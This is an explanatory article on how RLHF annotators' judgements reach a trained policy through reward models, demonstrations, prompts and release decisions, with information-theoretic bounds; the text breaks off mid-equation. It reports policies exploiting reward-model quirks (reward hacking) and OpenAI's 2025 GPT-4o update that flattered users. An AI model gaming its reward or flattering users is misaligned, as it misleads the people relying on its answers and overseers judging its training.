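# What a reward model passes from individual annotators to the trained policy

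## How do annotators' judgements reach a trained model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators, usually paid contractors, read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives any answer a single score. The language model that users talk to, called the policy, is then trained to write answers that score well. A few dozen people may supply most of the judgements, which raises the question of how much of their values, habits and perhaps even identities ends up in the policy.

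### The pipeline

The standard form of the method dates from the early 2020s, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches it as canonical. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models.

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model is trained to imitate them. OpenAI's training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts, most of which the annotators had also written. Their writing therefore influences the policy before any reward model exists, and this is one of several ways they influence it without going through the reward model.

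OpenAI's annotators then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The model was a language model with a final layer that outputs one number instead of predicting the next word. Each pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and the training formula has no term for which annotator made the choice.

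In the last step, the policy, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts for this step, none of them labelled by humans. Developers can then repeat the cycle by having annotators compare answers from the newer policy.

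Anthropic's counterpart, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), skipped the stage of human-written demonstrations. Annotators held open-ended conversations with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. Over about five weeks, the team retrained both the reward model and the policy roughly weekly on fresh comparisons.

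### From a label to a score

A label says only that one answer beat another, so the training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it, every answer has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that answer A beats answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

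P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The reward model's parameters are then adjusted to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the average of

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap is 0.8. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is then 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score would also have been larger, 0.69 in magnitude instead of 0.31, so the less likely choice would have had more than twice the effect on the scores.

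The reward model's prediction of which response an annotator will prefer depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same prediction as any other pair 0.8 apart. Because this leaves the zero point undefined, Ouyang and colleagues had to set it themselves, by shifting the scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero.

Some of what an annotator thinks is lost at this stage. Anthropic's interface let people rate how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues used these ratings only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. What remains can still predict choices well. On their helpfulness data, annotators chose the higher-scoring answer about as often as the difference between the two scores implied.

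The reward model usually goes through the data once. OpenAI's team found that several passes quickly made it overfit, fitting the comparisons it had seen at the expense of new ones. Even a single pass caused overfitting when they shuffled all the pairs together, because pairs from the same ranking are so similar. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt at once.

### What the policy sees

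During reinforcement learning the score is not the whole reward. The objective also contains a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another):

total reward = score − β × log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability the policy gives the answer, and p₀ is the probability the reference model gives it. The reference model is the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. OpenAI used 0.02, which subtracts about 0.09 points of reward when an answer has become a hundred times as likely as before.

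The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting their comparisons into two halves and training a reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The policy had begun to exploit peculiarities of that reward model that the other half of the labels did not support. Even so, the team set the penalty's coefficient at only 0.001, which typically kept the penalty below 0.1. The penalty therefore did little to keep the policy close to the reference model, and the team suspected it was unnecessary.

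In this step the policy is trained on prompts, its own answers and the scores of those answers, but not on labels or annotators' names. Anything it learns here about the annotators must therefore come through the scores. Anthropic's prompts are a partial exception, because 137,000 of them came from the comparison data, in which annotators had typed the human side of the conversation.

Direct preference training, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method, does not use a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines this class of methods as taking gradient steps directly on the preference data. The policy therefore trains on the annotators' choices and the text of both answers, whereas in the classic pipeline only the reward model trains on them.

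Many experiments on annotators' influence use this shortcut, or use another language model as the judge instead of a reward model trained on human labels. If a trait reaches the trained model in these experiments, that doesn't show it would also pass through a reward model.

### Who gave the labels

Groups of annotators were small in 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. If the reward model's training prompts had been split evenly, each contractor would have ranked responses to about 830 of them. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by just one contractor each. Where Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement, annotators agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 per cent gave their nationality as Filipino, 22 per cent as Bangladeshi and 17 per cent as American, and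 about three quarters were under 35.

Anthropic drew on a larger pool, but a few workers produced most of the data. It recruited US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and later hired others through Upwork. When Bai and colleagues looked for people to keep on, they found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80 per cent of the data. They then sent priority tasks to a "select" group of around 30, half from each platform. The MTurk half usually made 80 to 85 per cent of the group's weekly comparisons. The 20-worker figure may not hold for the finished dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, because the workforce changed after the selection. If it did hold, those 20 workers would have made about 6,500 comparisons each on average.

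Anthropic also gave its annotators more freedom than OpenAI did, so one person's outlook could affect its labels more. OpenAI screened candidates partly on agreement with its researchers, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting labels reflect the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'. Anthropic gave some instructions, such as that lying is not helpful, but largely left annotators to decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Its researchers agreed with the annotators' choices only about 63 per cent of the time.

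Outsiders know much less about current models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI developers on what they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the indicators had been revised and some of the companies were new. Training data was among the most opaque topics. According to Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it, and the balance of human and AI-generated labels behind the latest models is unknown. Lambert also writes that developers who buy such data agree on long written instructions with the vendor, which then delivers the data in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks.

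Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models). *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures from a report by The Information and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the customers. Mercor says some 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine. The feature follows a contractor who joined several hundred people on one project. They wrote prompts, then ideal answers, then long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the company whose model they were training only as "the client".

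Annotators who write criteria provide a written standard for others to apply, whereas the contractors of 2022 mostly provided choices. A platform of 30,000 people does not imply that the labels behind any one reward model come from many of them. At Anthropic in 2022, 143 workers answered the demographic survey, but a group of about twenty had done most of the early work.

### What might pass, and how

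Four kinds of information could travel from these people to the policy, and evidence for one is poor evidence for another.

The text of the training examples is the most literal thing that can reach a trained model. A model might reproduce a phrase from a preference pair, or treat a prompt differently because that prompt was in its training data, without revealing anything about the person who chose between the answers.

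RLHF is meant to transmit the preferences that most annotators share, but it also transmits their shared mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges on simple questions partly because they told annotators to reward epistemic humility. Anthropic's annotators often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Replacing any one annotator would not remove shared preferences like these.

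Traits of a group or an individual are values and habits that the pool as a whole does not share, such as a political leaning or one prolific worker's fondness for bullet points. Ouyang and colleagues made an early measurement of how much a reward model depends on its particular annotators. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent on the held-out group, against 72.4 per cent on annotators whose labels the models had trained on. Most of what the reward models learned therefore applied to people they had not trained on. But all five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, and the average gap can be small even when the gap is wide on the few prompts where values differ.

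An annotator's identity is separate from their moral or political views. Identity here means whether a given person worked on the data, or which person made a given choice. It could leak through a quirk with no moral content, and a political leaning could reach the policy without identifying anyone.

The claim under test is that different annotators give different labels, that reward models trained on those labels score answers differently, and that policies trained on those scores behave differently. This can fail at any step. Screening and instructions may lead different annotators to give similar labels. The reward model may fit the pooled labels without reflecting any one annotator's judgements, although that is less likely where one person labelled most of a topic. Two reward models may also differ only in how they score answers that the policy never produces or that the KL penalty steers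 it away from. An experiment on the whole process would have to swap the annotators, keep the prompts, instructions and reference model fixed, and then look for a difference in what the policy writes.

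## Is the reward model the only route from annotators to the policy?

In most of the pipelines that developers have described, annotators also influence the policy in other ways. Their comparison labels may reach it only as scores, but the same people often write example answers, type prompts, correct the model's text and judge finished versions, and each of these jobs affects the policy separately. Labels are also only part of what goes into a reward model, because developers build it from a language model already trained on a vast amount of other text.

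### Answers and edits

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT also wrote its demonstrations, so the policy also learned to predict their sentences word by word. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on these demonstrations 16 times over. It was overfitting after the first pass by the usual measure, loss on unseen examples, but they continued because further passes improved both its reward model scores and people's ratings of its answers.

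Demonstrations also affect the later steps. In Ouyang and colleagues' recipe, the reward model starts from the fine-tuned model, which is also the reference model for the KL penalty. A habit the policy picked up from demonstrations tends to stay unless the reward model scores some other behaviour highly enough to outweigh that penalty.

Bai and colleagues used no demonstrations. They started from a model they had trained to behave as if every conversation began with sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They considered this closer to prompting than to supervised training.

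Annotators can also write part of an answer. For Meta's Llama 3, they chose between answers from two different models and rated the strength of their preference on a four-level scale. They could then edit the answer they preferred or tell the model how to improve it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), some prompts came with three ranked answers, with the edited one on top. An edit can add a fact, a phrase or an opinion that neither model's answer contained.

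### Prompts

A prompt carries its writer's interests and assumptions, and it determines which subjects the policy practises. It carries no verdict on any answer.

OpenAI's contractors wrote three kinds of prompt: tasks they invented, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks based on what applicants on OpenAI's waiting list wanted to do. OpenAI used these prompts for the demonstrations and the reward model's data but not for reinforcement learning. Anthropic did reuse its annotators' prompts in reinforcement learning, and added 369,000 written by a language model. It gave the model about ten good human prompts at a time to produce more like them, so the annotators' interests probably influenced the artificial prompts too.

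In longer conversations, a prompt can reflect annotators' earlier judgements. Lambert explains that when annotators compare answers at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the answer they chose, so that answer becomes part of the next prompt.

Anthropic's annotators helped decide which prompts an Amazon model practised on four years later, although their labels did not affect how its answers were scored. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training an open model in eight stages, the last of which was reinforcement learning against a reward model. That stage used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. Chang, Cheng and colleagues used the dataset's answers and preference labels only for a preliminary analysis. An existing public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the policy's answers.

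When Chang and colleagues took prompts from the whole HH-RLHF set, without first removing examples with empty or broken answers, the model became noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. Prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, made the model worse at scientific reasoning, apparently because the reward model could not score answers to them reliably.

### Choosing which version to release

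People who compare finished models influence the policy by selection. They cannot give a model a new trait, but they can decide whether a model with a particular trait is kept or rejected. In the main evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors judged whether a model trained on their own preferences had improved. Ouyang and colleagues checked the result with a second group of annotators who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first.

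The people whose judgement decides whether a model is released can be different from those whose judgement shaped its training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update. The company began to withdraw it three days later and afterwards called the launch the wrong decision.

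Users had also influenced that update during training, through a reward signal OpenAI had added based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users who rate responses this way are in effect annotators without instructions or screening. Lambert notes that some applications use customers' comparisons for training and others only for evaluation.

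### Direct preference training

The routes described so far run alongside the reward model, whereas direct preference training does not use one. DPO is one such method, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, names another, identity preference optimisation (IPO).

A short derivation from the reinforcement learning objective, score − β × log(p / p₀), shows how DPO manages without a reward model. For any one prompt, the policy that does best on average under this objective has

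p = p₀ × e^(score/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

score = β × log(p / p₀) + β × log Z

Every policy therefore implies a score for every answer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe this as an implicit reward. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and since both answers have the same prompt, the term with Z cancels:

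P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [log(p_A / p₀_A) − log(p_B / p₀_B)]))

DPO adjusts the policy's own probabilities until this formula fits the annotators' choices. The Llama 3 team set β to 0.1. Giving an annotator's choice a probability of 0.69 takes a score gap of 0.8, so the policy must make the preferred answer about 3,000 times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was under the reference model (e^(0.8/0.1) = e^8 ≈ 2,981). Answers in Llama 3's comparisons averaged 284 tokens, or word fragments, so if the whole change fell on a preferred answer of that length, each token would become only about 3 per cent more likely on average.

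Llama 3's version of DPO added a term that raised the probability of the preferred text itself. When the preferred answer was one an annotator had edited, training would have moved the policy towards that person's wording.

The Llama 3 team also used a reward model, but to select data for supervised fine-tuning. The policy generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the team used the reward model to pick the best ones. After fine-tuning on these, the team applied DPO, and it repeated the whole cycle six times. The team had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and gave better results. Not all traits in the data passed through to the policy, because the team removed or altered examples with too many emojis and exclamation marks, and limited the share with stock apologies such as "I'm sorry".

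### Where the premise holds

In the classic pipeline, with a separate reward model and PPO, comparison labels reach the policy only through the reward model. The annotators who give those labels usually influence the policy in other ways too. For the reward model to be their only route, they would have to supply no demonstrations, edits or prompts, have no vote on which version to release, and have had no influence on the starting model.

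The reward model was clearly not the only route from annotators to the policy in InstructGPT or Llama 3. Anthropic's 2022 assistant comes closer, since its annotators wrote no demonstrations, but it was trained on their prompts. The last stage of Rufus-Air comes closest. The people who labelled the training data for the Skywork reward model could affect that stage only through the model's scores, unless they also wrote the prompts.

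The supervised fine-tuning of Amazon's Rufus-Air used about nine million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain text by other trained models, such as DeepSeek-R1. The annotators behind those models may have influenced that text and, through it, Rufus-Air.

Pretraining data may also carry annotators' influence. OpenAI's instructions for its InstructGPT contractors are public, as are Anthropic's comparisons. The web text used to train a later model may therefore include these instructions and some of the annotators' actual preferences, before anyone collects a label for that model. This is speculative for any particular model, but it makes it harder to be sure that a starting model is free of annotators' influence.

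### Written principles and AI judges

Developers now also write down how a model should behave and have a language model apply those guidelines. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model rather than a person ranks the answers. Constitutional AI is a form of RLAIF in which that model follows a list of written principles.

According to Coyne, the judgement of two groups enters this way. The designers choose the principles, which are specific enough to contain some of their own preferences. The judge then interprets those principles in a given case using its pretraining data, which reflects the views of the people who wrote it. If the judge is itself a chatbot that went through RLHF, the annotators who helped train it may affect its rankings too.

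In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported that the company was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list of principles. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), presents the document as an explanation of why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the text directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access models and notes that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

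A developer can also train a model directly on the text of such a document, without any scoring. Before Anthropic published the constitution, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Willison (2026) reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the document was used in training. A model trained on a developer's instructions to annotators might learn them in the same way.

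OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In 2025 the company listed agreement with the Model Spec among the factors it considered in defining reward signals, along with correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) arranges the guidance under five values and drops much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind the principles.

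These documents mainly reflect the judgement of company staff, but other people can contribute. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, a variant in which an outside group, picked for example to be representative, chooses the principles. In another variant, Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model extracts principles from annotators' choices. Annotators' shared preferences could then reach a policy in written form, though a habit unique to one annotator would probably not become a general principle.

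Human labels can also carry the designers' judgement, since OpenAI screened its contractors partly for agreement with its researchers. Coyne gives the threshold as 75 per cent. If OpenAI's annotators shared an opinion, OpenAI may therefore have selected them for it.

### The reward model's own base model

A policy that learned from annotators only through a reward model could still have values that none of them expressed, because the reward model starts as an existing language model, called its base model. Christian and colleagues asked whether the base model's values survive training on preference pairs.

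They examined ten reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Six were built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. Using a method that Christian and others had introduced in 2025, they gave each reward model a question with a one-word answer and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. When the question asked for the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

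To test this more systematically, the team used a psychological dictionary that sorts words into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "friends" and "love"). They scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked about the worst thing, which is good evidence that the scores depended on what the words meant and not just on how common they were.

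The differences were moderate, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.40 to 0.43. They were also relative, since both groups of models had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten best-scoring tokens across the whole shared vocabulary. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave a less clear result. Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models to words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models also gave the higher scores when the question was about the worst thing. Some models may score those words highly whatever the question.

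The team then looked for the agency and communion difference in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the first dictionary, and found the same pattern. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so it predated any preference labels used in the models' later training. They also treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, using DPO's log ratio but weighting it so that words unlikely under both models hardly counted. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, the implicit reward toward Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

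Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same data and training settings for both. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from a Skywork dataset, and the others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection called Unified Feedback.

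On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then levelled off before closing. The Gemma-based model had moved towards agency words and the Llama-based one towards communion words, so the labels had an effect. Across the runs, the gap shrank as the amount of data increased, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it.

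Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B were an exception. They leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and on the Skywork data their distance from the others did not shrink, even after about 100,000 comparisons. The gap was also large between Llama- and Gemma-based models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that group used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and this may have preserved its values too.

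The figure of 100,000 comes from two small models and a single contrast between values, so it is not a general threshold. The paper suggests that removing many biases at once could take more data. OpenAI and Anthropic both had more than 100,000 pairs in 2022, though many of OpenAI's overlapped. HelpSteer3, one of the largest recent public sets of human preferences, has about 38,000.

Christian and colleagues did not train policies on their reward models, so they did not observe these differences in a chatbot's answers. One-word replies are also far from ordinary use. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, and a base model can influence the result through both the reward model's scores and the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point. The policy and reward model can start from different model families. Rufus-Air's policy, for example, began as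 a GLM model and its reward model as a Qwen model, although a newer one than Christian and colleagues tested.

A value found in a policy may come from the pretraining of the policy or of the reward model, or from a company's written principles, rather than from any annotator. Some studies of group values find that a chatbot shares an outlook with the people who rated it. This is weak evidence that the annotators passed on that outlook unless there is a comparison model that had different annotators but the same base models for its policy and reward model.

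## How much information can a reward model pass on in principle?

When the reward model is the only route from annotators to the policy, information theory limits how much information can get through, but the limits are too loose to hide an annotator's identity. This holds even though an annotator's outlook has to pass through simple choices and then through a single score for each answer.

### The bottleneck argument

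The route is a chain:

annotators' traits → labels → reward model → policy

Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is what someone learns from a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. The data processing inequality states that no step in a chain can add information about where the chain began:

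I(traits; policy) ≤ I(traits; reward model) ≤ I(traits; labels)

If the labels hold no information about annotators' politics, the policy can't hold any either, however long the training.

The inequality applies only if the annotators' traits make no further difference to the policy once the reward model is fixed. The prompts, the reference model and the choice of which version to release must be the same whoever the annotators were. InstructGPT does not meet this condition, because the contractors who ranked answers also wrote demonstrations. A contractor's turn of phrase could have reached the policy through the demonstrations even if it never affected a comparison.

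Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, a preprint by an independent researcher, adds a stage before the labels. People compress their values into a judgement and then express that judgement as feedback, so the narrower of the two stages limits the whole. Cao combines this with Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing. Someone who has I bits of information about which of M equally likely possibilities is true will guess wrong with probability of at least

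1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot by itself reduce a model's error below a certain floor. This floor assumes that the amount of feedback information about each target is fixed. But a lasting trait can affect every label a person gives, so evidence about it adds up as they give more labels.

### What a label carries

A choice between two answers has two outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. Labels with more possible outcomes can carry more. Llama 3's annotators picked an answer and one of four strengths of preference, so each label had eight possible outcomes and carried at most 3 bits. The 36 preference pairs from one of OpenAI's nine-answer rankings carry at most 18.5 bits in total, because nine answers can be ordered in only 362,880 ways.

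Published figures for the information in a preference label are sometimes imprecise. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts human feedback at about 1 to 2 bits per comparison, but a choice between two answers alone carries at most 1 bit. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge's labels as carrying one bit per sample, but the judge picked the best and worst of five answers, which allows 20 outcomes, or up to 4.3 bits.

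Much of a label may have nothing to do with what annotators have in common. Suppose a label is equally likely to favour either answer, and matches the annotators' shared preference 75 per cent of the time. The information it carries about that preference is

1 + 0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 = 0.19 bit

The other 0.81 bit is noise, such as a slip of the mouse, or personal taste, such as a steady liking for bullet points. The calculation can't separate the two, although only personal taste reveals something lasting about the annotator.

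The 75 per cent figure is an assumption, and it is not the rate at which annotators agree with each other. OpenAI's annotators agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Two annotators would agree that often if each independently matched the shared preference 84 per cent of the time. Each label would then carry about 0.37 bits of information about that preference.

These fractions of a bit add up over a large dataset. If Anthropic's 20 most prolific workers made about 6,500 comparisons each, one worker's labels would contain up to 5,300 bits of noise and taste, while identifying one of 40 annotators takes only log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits.

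Even a weak habit can be detected from enough labels. An annotator with such a habit might pick the answer with bullet points 60 per cent of the time, while someone without it would pick that answer half the time. A single choice gives less than a hundredth of a bit of information about whether the annotator has the habit. Five hundred choices would be enough to tell with an error rate of about 1 per cent, if they were known to come from the same person. Pooling everyone's labels without names makes the habit much harder to detect.

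A reward model has more than enough capacity to store its annotators' choices. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, cites earlier experiments in which neural networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a reward model with 3 billion parameters could hold 6 billion bits, while the choices in Anthropic's whole 2022 dataset contain at most 160,000. Each score conveys little information, but a reward model can score any number of answers.

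### What an answer reveals

Users face a second limit because they see the policy's answers and not the reward model. Suppose a developer trains 40 reward models, each on one annotator's labels, and then trains a policy against each, always starting from the same reference model. Someone receives one answer from a randomly chosen policy and tries to work out which reward model that policy was trained against.

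Write pᵢ for the probabilities that policy i gives to the possible answers, p̄ for the average of all 40 policies, and p₀ for the reference model. The information that the answer carries about i is the average KL divergence of pᵢ from p̄. Since log(pᵢ/p₀) = log(pᵢ/p̄) + log(p̄/p₀), averaging over answers and policies gives

average KL(pᵢ from p₀) = I(reward model; answer) + KL(p̄ from p₀)

Because KL divergence is never negative, the information one answer gives about which reward model was used is at most the policies' average KL divergence from the reference model.

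KL divergence is usually measured in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. An average of 10 nats would allow an answer to carry 14.4 bits, nearly three times what it takes to name one of 40 annotators, so limiting an answer to a few bits does not by itself protect identity. In training by Bai and colleagues, the KL penalty typically stayed below 0.1 with a coefficient of 0.001, so the KL divergence could have been as high as 100 nats, or 144 bits.

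The equation also shows why the policies may carry less information about the annotators than they could. Its last term measures the shift from the reference model that the policies share. If all 40 had learned only the same politeness, each could be 10 nats from the reference model while their answers revealed nothing about the annotator. Measuring how the total divides between shared and annotator-specific changes would require training policies on different annotators' labels and comparing them.

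A very small KL divergence offers some protection. At an average of 0.35 nats, or 0.5 bit, Fano's inequality implies that a guess based on one answer will be wrong at least 72 per cent of the time. But the limit applies to each answer separately. Twenty independent answers could carry up to 10 bits, so someone who keeps asking may guess correctly more often.

All of this assumes a shared reference model. If each annotator had also written the demonstrations for a separate reference model, the answers could identify the annotator even if the KL divergence were zero.

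### Recovering the reward from the policy

The policy assigns a probability to every answer to every prompt, and together these probabilities can hold far more information than a handful of sampled answers.

The ideal policy, p₀ × e^(score/β) / Z, determines the reward model's score for every answer, up to a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, uses this relation to derive the method and shows that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the ideal policy unchanged. Suppose β is 0.02, and the ideal policy makes answer A 100 times as likely as before training and answer B half as likely. The reward model must then have scored A higher than B by 0.02 × log(100/0.5) = 0.106.

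The step from reward model to policy can therefore preserve everything except that constant, which the annotators' comparisons never determined. If a reward model had memorised one person's odd verdict, an ideal policy trained on its scores would contain that verdict too. This is the main objection to treating the reward model as a filter.

Recovering the scores requires the policy's probabilities, the reference model's probabilities, and β. Without β, one can recover only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. A developer has all three, but an outside user often sees only text.

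Even with full access, the raw numbers can be misleading, so Christian and colleagues gave little weight to tokens that neither model would use. To test this weighting, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words related to authority. The weighted version identified those words better than the alternatives. This shows that a shift in values can be detected from a model's probabilities, but because the fine-tuning was supervised, it doesn't show that a reward survives reinforcement learning intact.

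Other researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) proposes treating the answers of an RLHF-trained model as expert demonstrations. *Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses on preference pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and reports better results than earlier methods on models trained to be less toxic. *IR³* (2026) rebuilds the reward as a separate network, which auditors can analyse for signs of reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores without doing what people wanted. These methods are meant to recover the overall aim of the training, and one annotator's taste would be much harder to detect.

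### Where real training falls short

The ideal policy is what perfect optimisation over every possible answer would produce. In practice, the policy samples a few answers per prompt for a limited number of prompts, and training adjusts the policy according to the answers' scores.

Some kinds of answer never come up during training. If one annotator loved answers in verse, the reward model might have learned to score verse highly. But if the policy writes verse only once in a million tries, there is only about a 14 per cent chance that verse will appear even once in 150,000 samples. Unless verse or something similar comes up, the policy can't learn that verse would have scored well.

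Scores that are too close together also slow learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, or how widely a reward model spreads the scores of answers that the policy is likely to give. The paper proves a lower limit on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. This limit grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the limit tenfold. The limit applies even to a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. The proof assumes exact gradients and tiny steps, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

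The same reward model can separate one policy's likely answers better than another's. Whether an annotator's taste reaches the trained policy may therefore depend on which policy the developer is training, as well as on the labels.

Some algorithms also discard part of the score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 then have the same effect as scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that only the order of the scores matters in groups of two.

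This removes information about how strong a preference was, but it can also magnify a weak one. If two answers are equally good and one annotator's taste has separated their scores by 0.01, that gap has the same effect in a group of two as a gap of 5. Vojnovic and Yun also show that GRPO leads to a different policy from the ideal one above, so the formula for recovering the scores doesn't apply without changes.

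Finally, developers may stop training long before the policy reaches the ideal. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the scores of two reward models began to diverge after about 150,000 samples, which is a reason to stop around there. Stopping early probably favours strong, widely shared preferences, since large score differences change the policy fastest. Cao argues that once a policy has learned the useful part of the feedback, further optimisation tends to fit regularities of the feedback process itself. If so, longer training would pass on more of the annotators' quirks.

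### One bit per episode

Thinking Machines also makes a more general argument about how little reinforcement learning can absorb. It concerns policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO and GRPO belong. In the simplest of these, each episode (one answer and its reward) changes the policy by

update = direction × advantage

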